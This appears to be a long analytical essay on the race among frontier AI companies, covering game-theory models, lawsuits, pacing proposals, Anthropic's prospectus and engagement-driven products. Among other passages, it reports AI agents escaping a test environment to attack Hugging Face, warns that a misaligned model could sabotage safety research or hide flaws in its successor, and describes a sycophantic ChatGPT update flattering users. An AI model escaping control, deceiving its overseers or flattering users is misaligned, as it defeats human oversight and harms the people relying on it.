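Both firms know exactly how dangerous the race is, but each does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. Both therefore hurry, and each can expect 30. If both had taken care, each could have expected 40, and the risk to everyone would have been half as large.

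Hurrying raises a firm's expected winnings by 20 and the chance of disaster by 2.5 percentage points, whatever the rival does. Care is therefore the better choice only if a disaster would cost the firm more than 800, eight times the prize. A company can hardly lose that much, because its owners lose at most what the company is worth, and it doesn't pay for harm to everyone else unless a law makes it pay.

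An executive who expects to die in the disaster might well put the loss at more than 800. But that would give him a reason to slow down only if he also believed that his own haste added to the risk. If he thinks it adds only half a percentage point, the threshold rises to 4,000, and if he thinks someone else would build the same thing regardless, no loss is large enough to make him slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes such a race, in which coming second is so bad that the players press on however large the shared catastrophe.

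*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) set out a more general model two years before OpenAI existed. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

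When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level equal to the maximum skill divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1 (full safety). With two teams, a maximum skill of 1 and full enmity, safety is one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%, because a team that will probably lose has less reason to worry about what happens if it wins. With two teams and half the enmity, the risk disappears.

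The industry's history fits the model well. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) writes that OpenAI grew partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and that Anthropic and xAI later grew out of distrust of OpenAI. The founders of each new company thought they would be more careful than their predecessors, but each company added another competitor to the race.

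The model makes strong assumptions. Teams choose their safety level once and can't adjust it in response to each other. They all feel the same enmity, and they care only about who succeeds and whether disaster strikes. The model also assumes that only the winner's precautions matter, but the AI models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental, and no one had yet won the race.

Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes the race more dangerous depends heavily on their assumption that each team chooses only once. In their model, the risk for two teams with full enmity rises from 50% to 67% once each team knows its own skill. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) model firms that can watch each other and stop at any time, and find that openness usually helps. If the danger is small compared with the profits, a firm keeps racing whatever its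 rival does. If the danger is large, each firm wants to stop as long as the other does too, but both race until disaster if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop.

The two-firm example changes in a similar way if the danger depends only on the winner, as Armstrong and colleagues assume. If only one firm hurries, the risk is then 8.5%, because that firm usually wins. Whatever the other firm does, hurrying is better if a firm's loss from disaster is below about 570, and care is better if the loss is above about 1,330. Between those figures, each firm does best by copying the other, so two firms that trusted each other could both be careful.

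It is hard to tell which situation executives are in from what they say. Fudenberg and Koh quote Hassabis, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said "I think so," and Amodei agreed. But in the first version of the example, each firm would cheat on a pause even though it prefers a joint pause to a joint race, so both executives could mean what they said and still break the agreement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the premise that racing benefits the racer at all. It argues that racing increases the danger, makes opponents more likely to race, and may bring a smaller advantage than its supporters expect.

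Fudenberg and Koh's second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lends some support to Benton's demand for openness. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before anyone reacts. Antitrust law is another obstacle, as Benton warned. AI users in Florida and California soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to slow down, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

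### Risking other people's lives without asking

Häggström thinks competition explains the companies' behaviour without excusing it. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it begins to lift and asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but at least the driver asks. Häggström writes that Altman has asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives a new model might put at risk.

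Some risk is unavoidable, so the argument has to specify how much is acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI, since so much else threatens humanity and AI might help with it. Häggström doesn't name an acceptable level, but he puts the present risk well into double digits and thinks developers should have to show that it is small. He also points out that a 2% limit is no use if each company applies it to each new model, because after 35 releases at that level of risk, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

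Medicine requires informed consent, but Häggström concedes that this rule doesn't carry over well to AI. If everyone had a veto, nobody could build anything that affects many people, and anything short of a veto leaves some people exposed to a risk they refused. He proposes collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a main issue and voters understand it. In August 2025 he saw nothing of the kind. The US midterm elections of November 2026 came a little closer, since the Democrats who won control of Congress stress the need to regulate AI, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. But American voters can't consent for everybody else. Häggström wants American regulation first and binding international agreements soon afterwards.

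The taxi story is weak because the driver's speeding saves only five minutes. If advanced AI could cure diseases, delaying it would also kill people, and nobody asks them either. The companies therefore have a stronger case for speed than the driver does, but this doesn't show that a company should be the one to weigh the lives on each side.

This argument depends less on the companies' character than the other arguments against them do. Even an honest, highly skilled surgeon needs the patient's permission. If Häggström is right, even a company whose statements could all be believed would lack the authority to take this risk on its own.

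### The leaders' warnings in court

On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing new AI models. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful: building AI that improves itself; building superintelligence or AI as capable as people; and releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control.

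Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) devotes much of its opening to the defendants' own warnings about AI. The plaintiffs agree with these warnings, writing that "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They quote Musk on "summoning the demon", Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They even cite Zuckerberg's statement that superhuman AI raises safety concerns.

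Several of the quotations are weak evidence about the companies' present conduct. Altman's darkest remarks date from 2015 and 2016, long before ChatGPT, and Musk's remark about a demon dates from 2014. Anthropic provided stronger evidence that same week, when it said in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If insurers couldn't cover a disaster, the company couldn't pay for it either, which is why the firms in the example don't take care. But lawyers put every risk they can think of into a prospectus, because investors can sue over a risk the company left out and seldom over one it exaggerated.

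California's attorney general has sued OpenAI under the same law over the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that the models had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack entirely foreseeable. Its case requires no prediction about extinction, which would be harder for a judge to assess than whether a company supervised its tests properly.

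The nonprofits' suit could also change what the companies say. If plaintiffs can cite an executive's warning in a complaint, giving one becomes legally riskier, and the warnings that executives still give are more credible. But company lawyers will advise them to give fewer, and the public may hear less about real dangers. By the day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

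### Whether worried researchers should leave

Benton says his former colleagues think that less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay, especially the information and resources that insiders have.

The example gives some support to staying. If one firm is careful only because careful people work there, and they all leave while its rival is hurrying, the risk of disaster rises from 7.5% to 10%. Bengio answers that safety work at the companies doesn't slow the race enough, because it sometimes gives way to their main aim of releasing the next model. He would be right about a researcher whose work mostly makes a model more dependable and so easier to sell, but not about one whose findings stop a release, and outsiders can't tell how many of each the companies employ.

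Hubinger and Marks share Coxon's fears but have stayed at Anthropic. They know the systems better than almost anyone outside the company, so their choice is some evidence that a well-informed person can be frightened and still think the work there is worth doing. Their agreement also gave Coxon's charges more weight than another resignation would have. But a frightened person with a good job and valuable shares has strong reasons to find the case for staying persuasive, which is the trap Bengio says he fell into.

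Coxon described something less deliberate, an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in an interview for *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026), which Bengio quotes. He said people had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own part of it as safe as they could. A researcher in that state of mind might never leave, however bad things got, because no single new model would seem to change the situation. Someone who had decided beforehand what would make them leave would at least have a way to notice how far things had gone.

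## The view that safety-minded companies are worth trusting at the frontier

Anthropic's founders started a company to build AI even though they thought it might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. Anthropic has called this a "calculated bet", in a passage quoted by Lawfare, a site on law and national security. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others.

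The bet has four premises: someone will build powerful AI anyway, safety research needs the best models, rivals will copy a careful leader, and a successful company has more influence on the law. Anyone who accepts all four has a reason to prefer that Anthropic lead rather than a more careless company, and that preference requires less trust than believing whatever Anthropic says.

### Someone will build powerful AI anyway

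Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that holding back deprives humanity of AI's benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argued that the chance of disaster depends on how developers train, test and release their models, rather than being fixed like the odds in a roll of dice, so it matters who the developers are.

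Three weeks after ChatGPT came out, Grace (2022) questioned this reasoning in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. People who fear that someone will build a machine that destroys humanity often respond by trying to build a safer one first. Grace thought they should at least consider trying to stop anyone from building the dangerous one. The prediction that someone will build it anyway also becomes more likely to come true each time a company acts on it, as OpenAI's founders did and then Anthropic's.

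Even if someone would build powerful AI anyway, it matters when they build it. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If Anthropic's existence has brought that date forward by a year, then by his own reasoning the company has done serious harm.

He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field" and that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this, but he thinks its record supports the strategy. He has a fair case for the early years, since ChatGPT set off the rush, but a harder one to make for 2026, when, as Karpf observed, Anthropic was winning the race.

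### Safety research needs the best models

People have proposed pausing AI since at least 2023, and Amodei says he always wondered what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, and he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong.

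OpenAI has given a different reason for staying at the frontier. Altman has argued since 2023 that gradually releasing more capable models lets society adapt while the stakes are still fairly low.

Amodei's argument is convenient for a company that sells models. There will always be a better model to study, so a laboratory could use the same reasoning to justify each new one until one was too dangerous to study safely. Researchers also don't necessarily need to own the company that trains a model to study it. Outside evaluators with the access that Anthropic has offered them could do much of this research without adding another competitor.

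Supporters of this view reply that evaluators can study only models that someone has already trained, and only while the company gives them access. Some dangers also appear only in very capable systems. Researchers learned things from the July attack on Hugging Face that they could not have learned from a small model, although the attack was an accident.

### Rivals copy a careful leader

Amodei calls the third premise the "race to the top", and his second essay describes how it is supposed to work. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He has seen customers and journalists have a similar effect. The influence is stronger when it comes from the leading company, which gives Anthropic a reason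 to want to lead.

The evidence for this is mostly Amodei's own account, and he would be unlikely to say that the strategy had failed. Rivals also copy advances that make AI more powerful. When Amodei worked at OpenAI, he and other safety researchers trained steadily larger language models, and his team worked out "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. The whole industry has since relied on such laws to plan bigger models.

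In September 2026 OpenAI quickly copied a safety practice. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside a company, a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that within days OpenAI was also backing the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would make embedded evaluators compulsory. But Congress was under pressure to act after a summer of hacking incidents, so OpenAI might have made the same offer even if Anthropic had never existed.

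How much a careful company reduces the risk of disaster depends heavily on whether its competitors copy its practices. Suppose two careless companies are equally likely to build the first very powerful system, and whichever wins has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A careful company joins them, with the same chance of winning as each of the others but only a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it wins. The overall risk falls to 16.7%. If its entry makes everyone hurry, and this raises each company's chance of causing a disaster by a fifth, the overall risk returns to 20%. But if the careless companies copy enough of its practices to lower their own chance from 20% to 16%, the overall risk before any hurrying is 14%. Hurrying would then have to raise each company's chance by about 43% to cancel the benefit.

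Outsiders can see fairly well which practices spread. How much sooner powerful AI will arrive because Anthropic exists is a guess.

### A successful company has more say over the law

OpenAI stated the fourth premise in its 2018 charter, which says that advocacy on safety and policy would not be enough and that the company had to be at the cutting edge. *Two Anthropics* summarises Anthropic's version as the claim that a company at the frontier can "shape policy with credibility". Hassabis has similarly used his position to propose a US-led body that would set standards for testing.

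Influence is useful only if the company asks for the right laws. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described political institutions as slow and made policy proposals. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, objected that these proposals would not prevent a catastrophe, because governments need to restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not just its deployment. Amodei's November essay partly answers this objection. Two of its five principles for legislation concern development: one would limit how fast AI improves itself, and the other would limit the pace of frontier AI generally.

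Success also gives a company more to lose. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that on 19 November Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest stock market listing ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The day before the listing, critics published the MisAnthropic Statement on the dangers of the company's work. It now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks runs, led the statement, and he has also advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

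The prospectus suggests how these interests might affect judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from it that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. In September Amodei had written that companies must pursue this "very carefully, if at all". Both statements could be sincere, but a board that has told investors the business depends on recursive self-improvement will find it harder to conclude later that pursuing it is too dangerous.

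Anthropic answers that it would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Anthropic itself would judge whether the condition for stopping had been met. The sacrifices are on record, and how far they justify trust depends on how much the company gave up each time.

### Nine hours in September

The companies' September calls for a slowdown had been building since the summer. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by employees including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, stated that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation followed. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety requirements a few days before Amodei spoke.

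In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of AI agents worked together as a "fanatically devoted collective" against targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

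He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would let embedded evaluators check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with bans on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe, so training would continue throughout.

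Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, although he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and in an interview released the same day he gave safety work as a reason for delaying OpenAI's stock market listing. At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed working through.

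Headlines about four companies agreeing to slow down made the agreement sound more definite than it was. By the middle of the following week, the companies had offered quite different things.

| Company | What it would do alone | What depended on others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Admit embedded evaluators at once | Common standards and limits on pace, which needed rivals and government support; agreements with China |
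| OpenAI | Admit embedded evaluators; start safety work without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption | A federal framework of safety standards; a slower pace across the industry |
| SpaceX | Nothing specific | Having the leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models before release |
| Google DeepMind | Nothing specific | An industry standards body, already under discussion with Anthropic and OpenAI |

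No company promised to slow down unilaterally. Evaluators can report that a model is improving too fast but can't slow it down. Google's endorsement came from Hassabis, who doesn't run Google.

### "Just stop"

Sacks replied late that Saturday night that if Anthropic and OpenAI didn't slow down voluntarily, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Two days later, he told Bloomberg that companies have a basic duty to make their products safe and that these companies seemed to be bargaining with it, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. But he said he was open to audits by truly independent auditors. President Trump was more dismissive the same day, writing that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

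Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told Fox News on 20 September that a company that really believes its technology is unsafe can just stop without anyone forcing it to (凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026)).

Kratsios is right that no law requires Anthropic to train its next model. An executive who says the company has no choice means that the alternative is expensive. But Sacks's test doesn't work because, as in the two-firm example, even a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may do worse by slowing down alone. Its refusal therefore can't show that it was lying. The White House also risked nothing by making the dare, since officials who want AI to grow quickly could be fairly sure that the companies would decline.

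On 29 September Trump had lunch with the companies' leaders and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord providing for internal and external reviews. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him as seeing "tremendous self-policing". Amodei later wrote that the accord encouraged steps similar to his first one. The accord did not advance his second step, a shared limit on pace.

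### The waiver request and the antitrust suit

The antitrust law at issue is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Amodei wrote in his essay that the companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

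Four chatbot subscribers filed the resulting suit against the four companies in a federal court in California on 18 September. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the subscribers built their case almost entirely from these public statements. They call the slowdown an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and cite the waiver request as proof that the companies knew the agreement was legally risky. They want an injunction and three times their losses in damages. They don't claim that the companies' fears are fake.

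An obvious weakness of the suit is that four executives who say they favour a slower pace haven't necessarily agreed to do anything. The weeks of private talks could matter more, depending on what the companies discussed.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the waiver request "a ruse", but a company that asked for legal protection and was in court within a week can reasonably say that it needed the protection. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. The US Justice Department, for instance, will tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a planned collaboration. Sharing test methods is much easier to defend than agreeing when to release the next model, so the lack of a waiver is a poor excuse for not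 sharing them.

### What a conditional offer reveals

A company that wants a slowdown but fears losing the race will offer to slow down if the others do, and so will a company that doesn't want a slowdown but expects the others to refuse.

Suppose an insincere company would lose 10 from a joint slowdown, and gains 1 in reputation by proposing it. If the others have a 5% chance of agreeing, its expected loss is 0.5, which is less than the gain, so it makes the offer. At 20% the expected loss is 2, and it keeps quiet. A sincere company makes the offer in both cases, so the offer helps an outsider tell the two apart only if the chance of agreement is above 10%. Even then, it doesn't help an outsider tell a sincere company from a market leader that would profit from freezing its lead, because that leader would also be glad to see its offer accepted.

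By this reasoning, Amodei's third step was very weak evidence of sincerity, since he acknowledged that China's cooperation would be hard to get. The second became somewhat better evidence once three rivals had endorsed it within nine hours, although the White House remained opposed. His November legislative proposals were riskier for Anthropic because the midterm elections had made a law more likely.

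Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects will overtake them. As worded, this condition limits how much a company can slow down, but it doesn't justify refusing to slow down. If the lead is six months, American companies could slow down by three months without China's agreement.

A company can also show that it means a conditional offer by carrying out part of it before the condition is met. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and was running a 14-day version of the proposed "speed limit" on AI that builds its successors, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei had said in September that limits on the rate of progress needed the whole industry, but Anthropic evidently could do some of this alone. The embedded evaluators could report whether the limit actually delays anything, if Anthropic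 lets them publish their findings.

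## Whether automation and engagement revenue pull against caution

An automation business earns more as its AI learns to do longer and harder work without supervision, so delaying a model directly costs it revenue. Its leaders fear that this same kind of AI could escape human control. An engagement business earns more when people spend more time with its products. Its first conflict is with those people, who might be better off using the products less, and its income depends much less on having the most capable model. The two conflicts tempt companies into different mistakes, though critics often treat them as a single complaint about profit.

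### Anthropic's revenue and its computing bills

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, is the most detailed account of an automation business so far. According to Parekh, it puts revenue at $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026, revenue was $16.3 billion. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that 80% of that came from customers who pay by how much they use Claude, and that many of them have made no long-term commitment.

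A week later Anthropic added its results for the third quarter. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion, but an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed the $5 billion it had spent on computing power at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations.

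*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for computing. That is 13 times the company's annualized third-quarter revenue. Customers can cut their usage quickly, but Anthropic must pay for some of this capacity whether it needs it or not. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) adds that missing some payments could put the company in default on other agreements.

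Contracts like these make caution more expensive. In the second quarter Anthropic spent 48 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue. A delay that lost it a dollar of revenue would cost it about 52 cents if it could stop paying for computers it didn't need to serve customers, but the full dollar if it had to pay for them anyway. The idle computers could run safety tests during the delay, though they could equally well train the next model.

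Suppose revenue would have kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it did over the summer, but a safety delay holds it flat for one month before growth resumes. By a rough calculation, revenue in every later month would be about 12% lower than without the delay, a loss of $3 billion in a quarter that would have brought in $25 billion. This probably overstates the loss, since customers would keep finding new uses for the existing models.

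Anthropic could afford a month's delay, and it can't easily argue that one would ruin it. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In its November listing, it raised about $79 billion more before fees by selling 956 million new shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026).

### Selling the same ability that the company fears

In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic called the spread of AI "one of the largest opportunities in history to improve how humans live" (CBS News, *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"*). The prospectus also has 94 pages of risk factors, which warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", above all from systems that people misuse or that act with a high degree of autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Yet Anthropic plans to sell systems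 that work autonomously for long stretches. It wants Claude to take on assignments that last for weeks, and eventually to run millions of copies at once.

The conflict is sharpest when AI helps build its own successor. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June, that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Fortune (2026) noted that Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code the company adopted. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that its models increasingly do its research, "including our safety research", and that a misaligned model could undermine that work or plant flaws in the training of later models. A model that helps test its successor might miss or hide a fault, and the faulty successor would then help test the next model.

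In the November amendment, Anthropic went further and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese report on the amendment, Anthropic based this on internal estimates and expectations for its next models, and thinks no current model has reached that threshold. The company also admitted that its research had sped up sharply in the past and that it hadn't noticed in time. It doesn't intend to let Claude design frontier models without effective human supervision, even if that becomes possible, and is considering changing its framework to keep people in charge.

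Anthropic itself warned investors that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of autonomous systems. If so, a person could be "in charge" of building a model and approve every step while understanding few of them.

The admission about missed accelerations is better evidence than the talk of extinction. Anthropic's lawyers would have put general warnings in the prospectus anyway, but they had less reason to volunteer that a company which sells itself on careful measurement had failed to measure its own progress. The admission makes Anthropic look more honest but less competent. The claim that self-improving AI is near is harder to interpret, because it is both a warning to people worried about losing control and a sales pitch to investors who want to own the company that gets there first. IT之家 reports that sceptics will make this point.

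Commentators have read the prospectus in nearly opposite ways. Mills, writing for Axios, called its risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings and expected Anthropic's commercial ambitions to clash increasingly with its safety commitments. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company, and had also played down its willingness to pay for safety. Both may be right, because the warnings are extreme compared with those of other companies but mild compared with Amodei's essays.

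If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic described the risks more mildly to people buying its shares than it does to everyone else. One would expect the opposite if the warnings were meant to sell shares. The difference also suggests that the need to raise money affects what the company is willing to say.

Ordinary shareholders can't force Anthropic to hurry, since its founders and a trust without a financial stake control most of the votes and the board. But the company pays its employees partly in shares, so the people who would have to recommend a delay own shares that could lose value because of it.

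### OpenAI's target date

In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and automated research by March 2028, though he added that the company might fail completely. Announcing the dates helped the public, because governments can prepare for what they know is planned. But once a company has announced a date, its managers will find it harder to slow down, since any delay looks like failure to investors and staff. Anthropic has described automated research as a threshold that would trigger stricter rules, but it is still moving toward that threshold.

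OpenAI's staff already do much of their work with AI. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that the company's AI spending per researcher rose steeply in late July, and guessed that OpenAI had just given employees the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra.

Willison's weblog also carries a proposal for separating the sale of models from the race to improve them. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, but would let everyone else have access to it. The proposal criticizes Anthropic for choosing to do the opposite. Under this arrangement, the leader would improve its models more slowly but could go on selling them without losing customers. The proposal's claim that the frontier would then stand still is too strong, because a rival could still use the best model to overtake its maker. But the proposal shows that an automation company could give up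 some of the most dangerous uses of its models and keep its revenue.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It praised poor ideas, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

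Companies train chatbots partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the model to produce more answers that score well. In this update, OpenAI added a score based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It concluded that this had weakened the influence of the main score, which had been holding flattery in check. Suppose the main score gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks give them 0.5 and 0.9. If clicks count for 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, even if nobody at the company wants the chatbot to flatter users.

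OpenAI could have caught the problem before release. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the model because the standard tests looked good and a small group of users in a trial liked the new version. It later called this the wrong decision. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that people who tried the new version had also been more likely to return to ChatGPT every day.

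OpenAI deserves credit for withdrawing the model within days and explaining the mistake in unusual detail. But withdrawing a model works only for harm that can be undone. How OpenAI decided to release the model is more worrying for catastrophic risk, because a tester who suspects that a model is hiding its abilities may also have only a feeling that something is wrong.

In April 2025, ChatGPT carried no advertisements and OpenAI earned most of its revenue from subscriptions. A company can therefore have a reason to increase engagement before it sells advertising, if it needs a growing number of users to turn into subscribers or to show to investors.

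### Advertisements in chatbots

Altman said at Harvard in 2024 that he saw advertising as a last resort and found combining it with AI uniquely unsettling. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads on adults in the United States who used ChatGPT for free or had the cheapest subscription. The test began in February. OpenAI promised that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers or see users' conversations, and that no ads would appear next to sensitive subjects such as mental health. It also promised not to design ChatGPT to maximise the time people spend on it.

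Outsiders can check some of these promises. For example, a researcher could ask ChatGPT the same questions with and without advertisements and compare the answers. The promise about time is much harder to check because it concerns what OpenAI's engineers aim for when they choose between two versions of a model. The sycophantic update reached the public through such a choice.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned as the test began. She wrote in the *New York Times* that the first advertisements would probably follow the company's rules, but that she expected later ones to break them because the revenue would give OpenAI strong reasons to override its rules. Her prediction is about how incentives build up over years, so nobody could have confirmed it from the first few months.

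Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertisements and bought Super Bowl airtime to mock chatbots that have them. Because it sells mainly to businesses and programmers, it gave up little by doing so, and the promise is weak evidence that the company can be trusted.

### Lawsuits over deaths, and Meta's research on teenagers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a growing number of wrongful-death suits against companies including OpenAI and Google over claims that their chatbots encouraged people to harm themselves. The best-known case began in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In an amended complaint, they also accuse OpenAI of twice relaxing its rules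 on how ChatGPT should handle such conversations, to keep users talking.

OpenAI denies responsibility. It told the court that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. But on the day the family sued, OpenAI had conceded that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and a product that succeeds at keeping users engaged produces long conversations.

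Google and Character.AI, a start-up whose founders Google had rehired, agreed in January 2026 to settle suits brought by several families, including the family of a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had died. They did not disclose the terms. Companies settle for many reasons, so the agreement is not evidence that they caused any deaths.

The family in the Raine case alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into a week to launch it a day before a Google event. The *Washington Post* had reported in 2024 that employees complained of a similar rush, which affected tests for catastrophic harm. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful but it had cut no corners. If the employees were right, the rush weakened protection against both harm to individual users and catastrophic harm.

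Of the five companies, Meta has dealt the longest with evidence that its products hurt people. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal research on Instagram, including a 2019 slide that read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta replied that the newspaper had left out context, and that for most of the problems in the survey, more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

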